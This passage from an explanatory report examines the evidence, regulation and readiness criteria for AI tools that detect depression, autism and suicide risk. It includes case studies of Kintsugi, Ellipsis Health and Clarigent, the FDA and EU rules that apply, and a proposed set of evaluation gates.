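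Accurate alerts are also hard to produce. *Early warning signals of bipolar relapse* linked several patterns in phone data to the weeks before an episode, but even the best predictors fell short of the accuracy the researchers had set in advance as clinically useful. No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown that a sensor-based alert or diagnosis improved psychiatric patients' outcomes.

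Canvas Dx also appears not to have had a randomised trial of this kind. *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (2025) is a prospective study of its use in primary care. According to Resnik and colleagues' summary of such work, children were diagnosed several months sooner than at nearby specialist centres. That would benefit families, but without random assignment, some of the gap could reflect differences between the families or the clinics. The study also does not show whether the children developed better as a result.

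### How an accurate tool can leave outcomes unchanged

A correct alert helps a patient only if it tells the clinician something new, someone acts on it, and the action works. Suppose a clinic uses a tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity to monitor 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would relapse within six months. These percentages and the others in the table are invented.

| Step | Share who pass it | Patients left |
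|---|---|---|
| Patient would relapse | 20% | 200 |
| Tool flags the patient | 80% | 160 |
| Clinician did not already know | 50% | 80 |
| Someone responds in time | 70% | 56 |
| Suitable treatment is available | 60% | 34 |
| Treatment prevents the relapse | 25% | 8 |

The tool prevents 8 of 200 relapses. Staff receive 320 alerts, 160 of them false, or 40 alerts for each relapse prevented. Increasing the tool's sensitivity to 100% would prevent only two or three more relapses. If the clinic kept the original tool but answered every alert and had treatment for every patient, it would prevent 20 relapses.

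The weakest step will differ between clinics. Specialist teams may already know which patients are deteriorating, which could help explain the SmartBipolar result. In other clinics, staff may not read the alerts. Torous and Cipriani, in *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* (2025), cite a health system that offered mental health apps to more than a third of a million patients, but few clinicians adopted them and patient engagement was low. An earlier autism diagnosis will do little for a child who then waits a year for therapy.

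Small benefits are also hard to detect. Preventing 8 relapses per 1,000 patients would lower the relapse rate from 20% to 19.2%. A trial would need about 39,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, whereas the largest Danish trial had 201 in total. A null result in a small trial therefore doesn't prove that a tool has no effect, though a clinic might reasonably decide that such a small effect isn't worth the staff time.

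A trial's result also depends on its comparison group. Torous and Cipriani point out that almost any treatment looks better than a waiting list. A monitoring tool that comes with regular calls from a nurse has a similar advantage over ordinary care. To test whether the tool itself contributes anything, researchers could give both groups the calls but use the tool to time them in only one group.

### Rare harms and later software

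Randomised trials are poor at detecting rare harms. For example, a tool might wrongly assess a suicidal patient as safe, and a doctor might then cancel a follow-up appointment. If this led to one death per 1,000 patients, a trial with 67 people in the tool group, about as many as received the full system in SmartBipolar, would have a 6% chance of recording even one such death. For a 95% chance, the group would need about 3,000 people. Even then, researchers could not tell from a single death whether the tool was responsible, so clinics would have to keep collecting reports of harm after the trial.

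Trials also take longer than software updates. SmartBipolar began in March 2021 and its last patient finished in July 2025, long enough for a developer making yearly updates to replace a model four times. Canvas Dx's thresholds changed a year after its pivotal study was published, so the study's sensitivity of 98.4% applies to a version that gave fewer answers than the current one.

Repeating a randomised trial for every update would be impractical. If the old and new versions give different results for only 1% of patients when run on the same stored data, the old trial is probably still a good guide to how the tool affects care. A new version that gives results for twice as many patients needs at least a new diagnostic study, because the old trial provides the least evidence about patients who previously got no result.

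## Products in use and under regulatory review

A developer can offer a tool to patients without running any of these trials. The amount of evidence a regulator requires beforehand depends heavily on what the developer claims the tool is for.

### Regulatory routes in the United States

At a public meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee on 6 November 2025, the FDA explained how it divides mental health software. The table lists the main routes.

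| Route | Software it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not a device | General wellness support | Daily motivational tips to reduce stress |
| Enforcement discretion | Low-risk devices on which the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules | A "skill of the day" for people with diagnosed anxiety |
| 510(k) clearance | Devices similar to one already on the market | The 2025 versions of the two autism devices |
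| De Novo review | New types of device with low to moderate risk | Canvas Dx in 2021 |

High-risk devices need premarket approval, which is stricter than any of these.

When the FDA authorises a device through De Novo review, it sets conditions for all devices of that type, such as clinical testing and a plan for monitoring performance after sale. Later developers can use the 510(k) route if they show that their device is substantially equivalent to the authorised one. Apart from the autism devices, the FDA's only examples of authorised mental health diagnostics were tests that measure symptoms related to ADHD without diagnosing it. The first tool for detecting depression would therefore probably need De Novo review.

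A developer who makes a significant change to an authorised device normally has to apply again. Since 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the developer describes each change, such as retraining the model on more data, sets out how it will test and introduce the change, and assesses the benefits and risks. The developer can then make these changes without applying again, which can help keep the tool accurate, but a significant change it did not foresee would normally still need a new application.

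The same algorithm could be regulated differently depending on what its maker claims it does. A company could sell a voice model as a stress tracker for consumers or as an aid to diagnosing depression, and only the second would clearly need review. Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), an article by a consultancy that sells advice on FDA applications, describes three common ways companies avoid review. They call the product a general wellness product, rely on an exemption for software that supports clinicians' decisions, or add a disclaimer that it isn't intended for diagnosis.

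### Kintsugi's published study

Kintsugi, the California company behind the voice tool, chose De Novo review. Its main published evidence was *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*. Three of the paper's five authors were Kintsugi employees who held shares in the company. The researchers advertised on Reddit, Craigslist, Facebook and Instagram and paid participants $5 to fill in the PHQ-9 and talk about their day for at least 25 seconds.

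Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, 64,058 failed at least one eligibility criterion. Staff were screening out incomplete, duplicate and fraudulent surveys, so many of these exclusions probably reflect the problems of paid online recruitment. Another 6,574 people, 31% of those still in the study, supplied invalid audio, a problem more relevant to a clinic. The team divided the remaining 14,898 people into 10,442 for training and 4,456 for testing.

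If a clinic lost the same share of patients to invalid audio, and then about 20% of the rest to indeterminate results, about 55 of every 100 eligible patients would get a definite result. At the published sensitivity, the tool would flag about 39% of all depressed patients, assuming they were as likely as other patients to get a definite result. The losses might be smaller if the clinic asked for a second recording.

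The tool apparently had trouble with certain voices at every level of depression, and the people without a definite answer weren't mostly borderline cases. The study's supplement gives their average PHQ-9 score as 9.7, with a standard deviation of 6.1, compared with 9.7 and 6.7 for the whole test set. Their scores would have been much less spread out if the tool had mainly withheld answers from people close to the cut-off of 10.

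Nor were the missed cases all mild. At least half of the people whom the tool wrongly cleared scored 13 or more.

The tool's lower sensitivity for men looks like a serious weakness. The researchers suggest that the model was trained on too few men, or that it learned to associate masculine voices with a lower risk of depression. The balanced accuracies in the last column of this table, calculated from the published figures, help to narrow the problem.

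| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 74.0% | 68.9% | 71.5% |
| Men | 59.3% | 83.9% | 71.6% |
| Under 60 | 71.9% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| 60 and over | 63.4% | 86.8% | 75.1% |

The tool distinguished depressed from non-depressed people about as well among men as among women. The main problem was probably that men's scores were lower, so a single threshold was too high for them. A lower threshold for men would catch more cases but also produce more false alarms. The same may be true of older people.

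All of this is internal validation, because the training and test groups were recruited through the same advertisements. The labels also came from a questionnaire, and Kintsugi had to compare its tool with clinical interviews before the FDA would consider it.

### Four years of meetings with the FDA

Kintsugi had four pre-submission meetings with the FDA, where developers get advice before they apply. Each lasted an hour.

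| Year | Subjects |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Whether De Novo was the right route, and what to use as the reference standard |
| 2023 | Intended use, the reference standard again, pilot results and the design of the pivotal study |
| 2024 | Minimum sensitivity and specificity, the statistical plan and how to settle disputed diagnoses |
| 2025 | Design of studies on clinical usefulness, consistency of results and ease of use |

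The company had already run a pilot in which participants completed the PHQ-9 and a video interview with a psychiatrist, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Study*. The pivotal study began in March 2025. It was to recruit up to 1,000 English-speaking adults in the United States who reported some disruption to their daily lives, and to compare the tool's output with the SCID-5 interview.

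According to a copy of the study's registration published by Syfrah (2025), the target was a lower bound of at least 70% for both sensitivity and specificity. If 260 depressed people got a definite result, for example, the tool would have to flag about 75% of them for the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval to reach 70%. In the 2025 publication, the lower bound for sensitivity was 69.0%, which would have narrowly missed the target, even though the test set was much larger and the tool only had to match the questionnaire it had learned from.

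Other parts of the design made the target easier to reach. The main analysis counted only people to whom the tool gave a definite result, and compared those results with a "high diagnostic confidence" reference standard. This suggests it also left out people whose diagnosis was uncertain, the group in which EarliPoint did worst. The study excluded heavy smokers, people with voice disorders and anyone who had ever had a stroke, so a successful result would not have applied to these patients.

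The results of Kintsugi's pivotal study do not appear to have been published. The registration gave November 2025 as the expected completion date, but in February 2026 ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* still listed the study as enrolling. Companies don't always update these entries promptly, so the listing doesn't show how many people took part.

Accounts of Kintsugi's De Novo application conflict. An award entry on Digital Health Hub describes the review as "pending". In its closing letter, Kintsugi wrote that it had "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which a reader could take to mean it had succeeded. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the minutes of the November 2025 meeting, refers to an "upcoming" submission. Three months later, Innolitics reported that the company never got to file one. Hart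 (2026) reported in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* that the company ran out of money while waiting for its final submission.

The minutes and the later reports are consistent, and none of them mentions a refusal. Kintsugi most likely never filed a complete application, so the FDA neither authorised nor rejected the tool. "Pending" probably referred to the preparatory meetings.

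The company closed in February 2026. Nico reports in *4 Years in Limbo*, a newsletter about failed start-ups, that it had raised $28 million. Founder Grace Chang said that the company had spent more than $16 million on the FDA process and that finishing it would cost another $1 million to $4 million. Chang had told the FDA's advisers that waiting a hundred days or more for feedback was very hard on a start-up. Hart reports that government shutdowns added to the delay.

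Innolitics argues that the FDA requires too much before a tool can be sold, and that patients with undetected depression are harmed when a useful tool never reaches them. That harm occurs only if the tool works. After seven years, Kintsugi had published good evidence of a modest link between people's voices and their questionnaire scores, but nothing showing how well its tool agreed with clinicians. The company's closure is not evidence for or against the tool's accuracy.

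### Use before authorisation and the released model

Kintsugi's tool was in limited use while the company prepared its application. Chang described a clinic that ran it during a few hundred patient visits under research supervision. At a veteran's first visit for PTSD, it detected depression that Chang thought might otherwise have taken five or six visits to recognise. The clinic also used it to estimate how many visits each therapist's patients needed before they felt better, and shared these figures with new patients. Chang said this halved the number who dropped out.

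An anecdote about one veteran can't show how often the tool was wrong, and the drop in departures was measured without a comparison group. Telling patients that most people improve within four visits might keep them coming back whether or not a voice model produced the estimate. In its award entry, the company also claims that a large insurer had installed the tool on a platform handling 20 million calls a year, but it gives no accuracy figures from those calls.

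When Kintsugi closed, it released most of its technology for anyone to use, including a newer model than the one in the published study. The studied model was a four-layer neural network that worked on features extracted from the recording. Kintsugi's *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)* describes the new model, which is built on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software, and was trained on 863 hours of speech from about 35,000 people. The description calls the model "clinical-grade" but notes that only a predecessor has been peer reviewed. The published sensitivity and specificity therefore don't apply to the released model.

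The model's scope is also narrower than the company implied in its presentations. Chang told the FDA's advisers that the technology was "language-agnostic", but according to the released documentation, the model is only for recordings of one person speaking English, and noise may reduce its accuracy.

Users of Kintsugi's model can set their own thresholds and choose what share of people should get an indeterminate result, so two clinics running the same model could classify the same person differently. A member of the online community has converted the model into a smaller version for phones, published as *DAM TFLite Dynamic-Range Quantized Weights*. Kintsugi has released the model's scores and the matching questionnaire results, but not the recordings. Few developers in this field have shared as much, and the data make such versions easier to test.

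Hart raises the possibility of employers or insurers using the model to look for signs of depression without the safeguards of health care. Chang thinks underuse is the more realistic risk, because the organisations with the most to gain from misuse face the highest barriers to deploying the model. That may be true of a large insurer with lawyers, but a small employer can download the model for free. Companies that want to turn the model into a medical product face a different obstacle. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open releases often lack the detailed records of training and testing that regulators expect.

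### Ellipsis Health and real telephone calls

Most research on voice and depression uses recordings made specifically for the study. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, instead tested a model on 2,007 ordinary calls from Highmark Health, a US health insurer and care provider whose case managers phone members to help organise their care. On each of these calls, the case manager read out the PHQ-9.

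The model, from the company Ellipsis Health, combined an estimate based on the sound of the member's voice with one based on a transcript of the conversation. Staff covered the questionnaire part of each call with white noise in the recording and deleted it from the transcript. The developers tuned the model on 1,336 calls. For the other 671, they had to submit their predictions before they could see the scores.

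On those 671 calls, the AUC at the usual cut-off was 0.81, and sensitivity and specificity were both 72%. Unlike Kintsugi's tool, the model produced a result for everyone. Its estimates were off by an average of 4.06 points on a scale from 0 to 24. Assigning everyone the average score would give an average error of about 4.8 points if the scores were roughly normally distributed, so the model's error was about 15% lower.

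The blinded test and the messy, real recordings make this stronger evidence than a laboratory study, but the conversations may have made the task easier. About 84% of the test calls were with mental health case managers, and 56% of the members scored 10 or more. People often discuss their mood or treatment openly on mental health calls, and a model that reads the transcript can use what they say. Detecting depression that someone has mentioned is less valuable than finding it in a patient who called about a knee operation. Only 110 test calls came from other kinds of case management, and the model's scores agreed less closely with the questionnaire on those.

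The transcripts also included what the case manager said. A case manager who has just heard a member report severe symptoms may speak more gently or offer urgent help, which would help the model predict the score even with the questions removed. Karlin and colleagues acknowledge that errors in separating the two speakers affected the removal of the questionnaire, so some answers may have remained.

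The results for different groups of people also need checking, because the published AUC is exactly 0.81 in all 11 subgroups of the test set, including one with 51 people. Results for groups that small would normally differ by chance, so the researchers may have repeated the overall figure by mistake. The concordance between predicted and actual scores, where 1 is perfect, did vary, from 0.61 for the least socially disadvantaged members to 0.44 for the most disadvantaged.

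In 42 calls, the model and the questionnaire disagreed by at least two severity bands. Therapists who listened to these calls without knowing either score agreed with the model about twice as often as with the questionnaire. Some members may have played down their symptoms when asked directly. However, the therapists judged the same conversations as the model, so both could have misjudged someone who sounded well but felt terrible.

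No case manager saw the model's output during a call. Case managers spent nearly 20% of their time on the questionnaire, so a tool that replaced it could give them more time to help members in other ways. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many depressed members the tool would miss and whether case managers would stop asking about suicidal thoughts, which the model doesn't assess.

### Clarigent's app in Cincinnati schools

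Schools began using AI to look for suicide risk, though the evidence supporting it was much weaker. Clarigent Health grew out of research at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, which announced the company's founding in *Clarigent Health Brings New Suicide-Prevention Technology to Meet Mental Health Needs* (2018). Its app, Clairity, recorded a young person's conversation with a therapist and analysed the language. The model drew on a database of more than 1,000 suicide letters and on recordings from hospitals and emergency rooms, according to Soapbox Media's *Local man creates suicide prevention app*.

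A model could learn from these sources how people in crisis write and speak, but a school counsellor needs to notice the few students at risk among many who are unhappy, angry or bored. Suicide letters are also a poor match for conversations with teenagers. When the app launched, Clarigent Health described it as support for clinicians' decisions that gave them an additional "objective metric".

Clinicians used the Clairity app at more than 80 schools in and around Cincinnati. In a year-long investigation, the *Cincinnati Enquirer* obtained records from 65 school districts and interviewed clinicians who knew the app. The newspaper reported in *Cincinnati schools are using an app to identify suicidal kids* that none of the schools that had used the app could show that it worked.

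The Cincinnati Enquirer's follow-up, *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* (2025), describes a 2023 study that found the AI could identify signs of poor mental health. The company paid for the study, and its employees and consultants were among the authors. The reporters found no independent evidence. The company's own research showed that the model was trained mostly on white people's speech, which led some researchers to doubt its accuracy for other young people. The county's juvenile court tried the app in 2021 and dropped it two years later because of technical problems.

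The schools couldn't show that they had prevented suicides, which is unsurprising because suicides are rare. If 80 schools had 500 students each, and 10 in every 100,000 students died by suicide each year, that would be about four deaths a year. Even if the app had prevented half of them, nobody could have distinguished the drop from chance. But the schools could have recorded how often the app flagged a student, whether a clinician's full assessment agreed, and how many students the app missed. Nearly a decade of use could have produced thousands of comparisons between the app and clinicians.

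By early 2025, two months after the investigation appeared, the company had emptied its office and its website had gone offline. Schools that wanted to check the app's past results had no obvious way to do so.

### Mindstrong and near-infrared spectroscopy

Mindstrong, another US company, planned to track mental health through how people type, scroll and tap on their phones. In 2018 its co-founder Paul Dagum published a study of 27 people aged 18 to 34, comparing a week of phone use with their scores on standard tests of memory, attention and other mental abilities. The correlations were high, but the sample was very small and the study measured cognitive ability, not psychiatric illness. Mindstrong went on to offer remote therapy and psychiatric care, and closed in 2023. It does not appear to have published a trial showing that its typing measures could predict relapse. The public evidence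 for these measures advanced little while the company operated, though its commercial failure doesn't prove that typing patterns are useless.

Japan took a more cautious approach with near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the scalp to track blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. Patients wear a cap of sensors while they say words that begin with particular sounds. Since 2014, Japanese health insurance has paid for the test as an aid in diagnosing patients with depressive symptoms. Clinicians use it to help distinguish major depression from bipolar disorder and schizophrenia.

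The main supporting study (Takizawa et al., 2014) used data from seven sites. The test correctly classified 74.6% of patients with major depression and 85.5% of those with either of the other two disorders. If 80 of 100 patients with depressive symptoms had major depression and 20 had one of the other disorders, the test would assign 37 patients to the second group, but only 17 of them would belong there. Such a result could justify a closer look at a patient's history, but not a change of diagnosis. Insurance covers the test for just this limited role, and the coverage is not further evidence of accuracy.

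### What the FDA's advisers wanted to see

The November 2025 meeting was about devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices with some form of AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. It asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats adults with major depression, and then a series of riskier versions. In one, people with no diagnosis could buy the chatbot without a prescription, and it would diagnose and treat their depression without a clinician.

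For the prescription version, the advisers wanted trials with a stronger comparison than a waiting list and with participants who resemble ordinary patients. They wanted researchers to measure daily functioning as well as PHQ-9 scores, and to count the safety events the device missed. They also favoured using a device under a clinician's supervision before giving it more independence. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that they wanted the prescriber to receive information about the patient's use of the device.

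The advisers considered autonomous diagnosis much riskier. A clinician who diagnoses depression also has to rule out physical illness and other psychiatric disorders, judge severity and ask about suicide, and the advisers thought current AI couldn't do this reliably. They would want close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, tested methods for ruling out other conditions, extensive data from randomised trials, and a way for the device to stop or refer the user when its result is uncertain. A product that diagnosed several conditions would have to meet a still higher standard. For children and adolescents, they wanted large, well-controlled trials run with specialists, and were very uncomfortable with any use without a clinician.

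By these standards, none of the products above would qualify to diagnose depression on its own. Kintsugi and Ellipsis presented their tools as aids and never proposed that use. But the line between aiding a diagnosis and making one can shift as a product is used. FDA official Jay Gupta noted that future chatbots could analyse a user's typing rhythm, voice or facial expressions, and that people might not realise they were undergoing a medical assessment. The advisers wanted companies to monitor products after sale for this kind of drift from the intended use.

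Speakers disagreed about who should check software that changes constantly. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen argued that the FDA should examine the risk of drift before authorisation, because it too often approves products first and looks for problems later. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads a team developing a therapy chatbot at Dartmouth College, thought developers should continually test their own systems and the FDA should audit how they do it. Two researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted companies to let outsiders test their systems, for example with simulated patients in crisis.

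Jacobson's proposal is the most practical for frequent updates, but it relies on companies to report their own failures. Outside testing would reduce that problem. Testers can use simulated patients to check whether a chatbot responds dangerously to a particular message, but not whether it correctly diagnoses real people, because the tester decides in advance what illness the simulated patient has.

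### Changes since the meeting, and the rules in Europe

The advisers' views don't bind the FDA. In December 2025 the agency announced a pilot scheme called TEMPO for certain digital devices, including some for mental health. Selected companies may supply these devices before authorisation while they collect data on how patients fare. This could help a company in Kintsugi's position gather evidence before its money runs out, but some patients will use devices whose benefits are still uncertain.

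By mid-February 2026, the FDA hadn't cleared an open-ended clinical product built on a large language model, according to Innolitics. It had cleared two broader AI systems for reading CT scans, but their outputs are much easier to define and check than a conversation about someone's mood.

Authorisation doesn't guarantee that a product will stay on the market. Innolitics gives the example of Pear Therapeutics, which had three FDA-authorised treatment apps but went bankrupt in 2023, after reporting $12.7 million in revenue against $136 million in expenses. Insurers wanted evidence that the products worked and saved money in ordinary care, which the trials for the FDA hadn't supplied. Insurers may be even less willing to pay for a diagnostic tool, because its benefit depends on what clinicians do with the result.

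The European Union allows less diagnostic software to be sold without review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for AI in such devices.

The AI Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, with an exception for medical and safety purposes. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret that exception narrowly and give detecting burnout or depression at work or school as an example of a use that remains banned. An employer in the EU who ran Kintsugi's released model on staff calls would therefore probably be breaking the law. A school programme like Cincinnati's would at least have to show that its purpose was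 medical.

In Britain, as in the United States, whether a product is regulated as a medical device depends largely on the developer's claims. Under guidance that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published in 2025, a digital mental health product counts as a medical device if it has a medical purpose and its software does more than simple tasks such as storing information. But British rules derived from older EU law, and in 2025 they still placed some diagnostic software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers can declare for themselves that their products comply. A tool that needs an independent assessment in Germany could therefore have gone on sale in Britain without one.

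## Criteria for deciding when a tool is ready

Authorisation lets a company sell a tool, but a clinic still has to decide whether to use it, and for what. Several published sets of criteria can help, though each leaves out something a psychiatric clinic needs to know.

### Readiness scales

Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022) adapted NASA's scale to machine learning in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*. They added a level 0 for pure theory and ended every level with a review. The reviewers change as the technology matures, from the head of the research team at level 0 to representatives of everyone with a stake in the product at level 8. They recommend a period in "shadow mode" before release, in which the tool processes live data but nobody acts on its output. After release, any change to a component sends the system back to level 7 or earlier.

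These levels are good rules for building software, but they leave the main clinical question, what counts as working, to the developer. Level 8 requires showing that the technology works in its final form, and a company could define "works" as agreement with the PHQ-9. None of the levels specifically requires a comparison with clinical interviews or evidence that patients benefit.

Salvador-Carulla, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation of the technology readiness levels for impact assessment in implementation sciences*, developed TRL-IS, a version of the scale for research on bringing new practices into routine care. At level 7, the intended users try the final version in a real setting, and researchers can compare it with usual practice. This is closer to what a clinic needs, but the scale ends at release and has no level for monitoring.

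When ten raters used TRL-IS to grade six real projects, the reliability of their average score was 0.90 out of a possible 1. The standard formula for converting this to the reliability of a single rater gives 0.90 ÷ (10 − 9 × 0.90), or about 0.47. That is poor by the guideline the researchers cite, so two clinic managers who each graded a tool alone could easily disagree.

Adapted scales also put the same milestone at different levels. The table includes two more versions. One is from *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a 2026 review. The other, described in *The Need for Demonstrated Clinical Translational Evidence*, is one that an engineering journal asks its contributors to use.

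| Scale | Proof of concept | Regulatory clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (Lavin) | 4 | No fixed level |
| TRL-IS | 3 | 8, where developers start seeking a licence |
| Brain stimulation review | 4 | 9 |
| Engineering journal | 3–4 | 7–8 |

Canvas Dx, the autism tool, would have reached level 9 on the brain stimulation scale when the FDA authorised it, but only level 7 or 8 on the journal's scale. A level is therefore hard to interpret unless the person quoting it names the scale.

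Researchers use the term "proof of concept" loosely. *Mapping review of 'proof-of-concept' in mental health implementation research* (Woods, Lukersmith and Salvador-Carulla, 2024) found 22 self-described proof-of-concept studies. The reviewers classified only one as proof of concept and 18 as pilot studies, which rank three levels higher on a scale the reviewers had helped to adapt. They excluded medical devices, so the mislabelling may be less common among diagnostic tools.

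*From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping* (Altuna, 2026) presents a scale from dementia research that was designed for diagnosis. It grades digital tests of memory and thinking on five levels: technical feasibility, usability and acceptability, psychometric validity, diagnostic or biomarker validity, and readiness for clinical use. The review also lists 12 areas in which developers need evidence, including what clinicians will do with a result and whether a quick test merely moves work to another clinic, but it doesn't set a minimum accuracy or number of patients. Dementia researchers can check some tools against blood tests and brain scans that detect Alzheimer's disease, whereas psychiatrists have no equivalent for depression.

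### Levels of evidence and checklists

In *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, Fryback and Thornbury (1991) ranked evidence on six levels, by how far it extends from the image to the patient and society. The examples in the table apply these levels to a depression tool.

| Level | Subject | Example for a depression tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical quality | Most patients supply a usable recording |
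| 2 | Diagnostic accuracy | Results agree with clinical interviews |
| 3 | Clinician's thinking | A doctor revises a diagnosis after seeing the result |
| 4 | Patient management | More depressed patients get an offer of treatment |
| 5 | Patient outcomes | Patients have fewer symptoms six months later |
| 6 | Costs and benefits to society | The health gained justifies the cost |

Success at each level is necessary for success at the next, but doesn't guarantee it. Most research on psychiatric AI tools has stayed at levels 1 and 2. The Danish trials of phone monitoring went straight to level 5 and found no clear benefit.

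Radiology has more evidence at the higher levels, but still not much. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for published studies of 173 AI products on sale in Europe in March 2023. They found none for 34% of the products, and evidence at level 3 or above for 31%, up from 18% in 2020. Large trials in breast screening have appeared since the review. All of the products were certified for sale, so certification is a poor guide to whether a product improves care.

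*Beyond Accuracy*, a review of tests for infectious diseases, explains that companies' studies for the FDA mostly cover levels 1 and 2, but that insurers may want evidence from the higher levels before they agree to pay.

Fryback and Thornbury's ranking puts accuracy in the original sample and accuracy at a new hospital on the same level, although many psychiatric models fail when they move from one to the other. It also does not account for software that changes after testing.

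Checklists can help readers judge the studies themselves. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists what researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. STARD-AI (2025) does the same for studies of diagnostic accuracy. PROBAST+AI (2025) updates PROBAST, the checklist that Tornero-Costa and colleagues used to rate the risk of bias in mental health research.

None of these checklists sets a minimum level of performance for the tool. A team could report every item in TRIPOD+AI, avoid every source of bias in PROBAST+AI and still find an AUC of 0.55. The checklists help a clinic decide whether to believe a result, but the clinic has to decide for itself whether the result is good enough.

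### Eight gates

The gates in this table combine the yardsticks with lessons from the failures of psychiatric tools. The cheaper tests mostly come first, so that weak tools fail before anyone pays for a trial. The numbers are suggestions.

| Gate | Pass condition | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended use | The developer names the condition, the users, the setting and the action that follows each result | No result would change what anyone does |
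| 2. Sensor checks | Every supported device meets pass marks set in advance | The result depends on the device, or too many people get no result |
| 3. Internal validation | The model beats a simple baseline on people whose data played no part in building it | Age, sex or an earlier questionnaire score predicts as well |
| 4. External validation | The frozen model meets its accuracy target at two new sites, each with at least 100 people with the condition and 100 without | Accuracy misses the target at either site |
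| 5. Calibration and subgroups | Predicted risks match actual rates, and accuracy is adequate in every main group | The tool fails a group that the developer can't reasonably exclude |
| 6. Prospective comparison | In ordinary patients who also have a structured interview, the tool does more good than the cheapest alternative | A questionnaire does as well for less |
| 7. Effect on care | A controlled trial shows better decisions or outcomes | Clinicians ignore the results, or patients are no better off |
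| 8. Monitoring | Someone regularly checks results against a reference standard and has the authority to withdraw the tool | Nobody would notice a fall in accuracy |

To pass gate 1, a tool's stated use must be specific enough to test, such as "prompts a family doctor to give the PHQ-9 to an adult at a routine visit" rather than "detects depression." A use this specific also determines who should take part in the later studies and which errors matter most.

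Gate 2 covers the user's circumstances as well as the device. For example, *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* didn't collect information on conditions that affect the voice, so it can't show whether Kintsugi's tool works for someone with a sore throat.

The retracted brain-scan model for suicidal thoughts would have failed at gate 3, because it was developed using data from the test participants. The GLOBEM algorithms would have failed at gate 4. Even 100 people with the condition is a small sample, because a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

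Gate 5 requires much larger samples than most developers expect. Kintsugi's test set had 4,456 people, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity among Black participants ran from 64.0% to 79.8%, which was too wide to show that the tool detected at least 70% of cases in this group. Calibration also requires large samples, since a developer needs about 860 people with predicted risks close to 10% to show that their actual risk is between 8% and 12%.

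Developers can't assume that turning an older test into software removes its bias. Altuna cites a Spanish study of two short dementia tests that involve drawing a clock. Their AUCs were 0.88 and 0.84 overall, but only about 0.75 among people with little education. A tablet version could have the same weakness.

Gate 6 is the one developers are most likely to skip. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing psychiatric AI with standard care on effectiveness and cost. The comparison can favour very simple methods. In a study Altuna cites, a three-minute dementia test had an AUC of 0.851, and adding a short questionnaire for a relative raised it to 0.875. A new app would have to perform better than that combination.

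An accurate result can still do harm at gate 7. Chen and colleagues cite research in which AI recommendations did not consistently improve clinicians' choice of treatment, and wrong ones sometimes misled them. Kintsugi reported a 19-fold return on investment at one mental health platform, but that isn't evidence that patients recovered sooner.

Monitoring at gate 8 needs a budget. If 8.6% of users are depressed, a clinic would have to assess about 1,160 users to find 100 with depression and re-estimate the tool's sensitivity. A clinic that can't afford this could share the work with other clinics that use the same version of the tool.

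A tool that fails a gate can be tested again. But if the developer changes its threshold, the new version has to pass gate 4 again on people whose data were not used to choose that threshold.

### How the bar rises with the use

How accurate a tool must be depends on what happens to the people it flags. A few unnecessary questions about mood do little harm, but an unnecessary course of medication can do much more.

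Clinicians can express this as a threshold probability, the risk of depression at which they would be equally willing to act or not. A doctor who would accept nine false alarms to find one depressed patient has a threshold of 10%. Accepting only four, the weighting used in the Hong Kong study of caregivers' speech, gives a threshold of 20%.

A flag justifies action only if the positive predictive value is at least as high as the threshold. The table shows the specificity this requires at illustrative thresholds when 8.6% of patients are depressed and the tool detects 80% of them.

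| Use of a positive result | Threshold | Minimum specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt a clinician to ask about mood | 10% | 32% |
| Refer the patient for a specialist assessment | 20% | 70% |
| Support a clinician's decision to start treatment | 50% | 92% |
| Diagnose depression without a clinician | 80% | 98% |

At these minimums, using the tool is no better than taking no action for anyone, so a useful tool has to exceed them. More consequential uses also need stronger evidence. If a tool only prompts clinicians to ask about mood, a modest trial at gate 7 could be enough, provided it showed that they asked more of the right patients. A tool that guides treatment decisions needs a trial that measures symptoms and side effects. A tool that diagnoses people without a clinician also has to rule out other conditions, as the FDA's advisers noted, and 98% specificity for depression doesn't show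 that it can.

If clinicians start treating the tool's prompt to ask a patient more questions as a diagnosis, or a negative result as a reason not to ask, the tool needs evidence to support that use.

### Net benefit

A tool can clear the minimum and still be worse than a questionnaire. Net benefit puts both on the same scale. It is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, with the false positives weighted by how much harm one is judged to do:

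Net benefit = (true positives ÷ *N*) − (false positives ÷ *N*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

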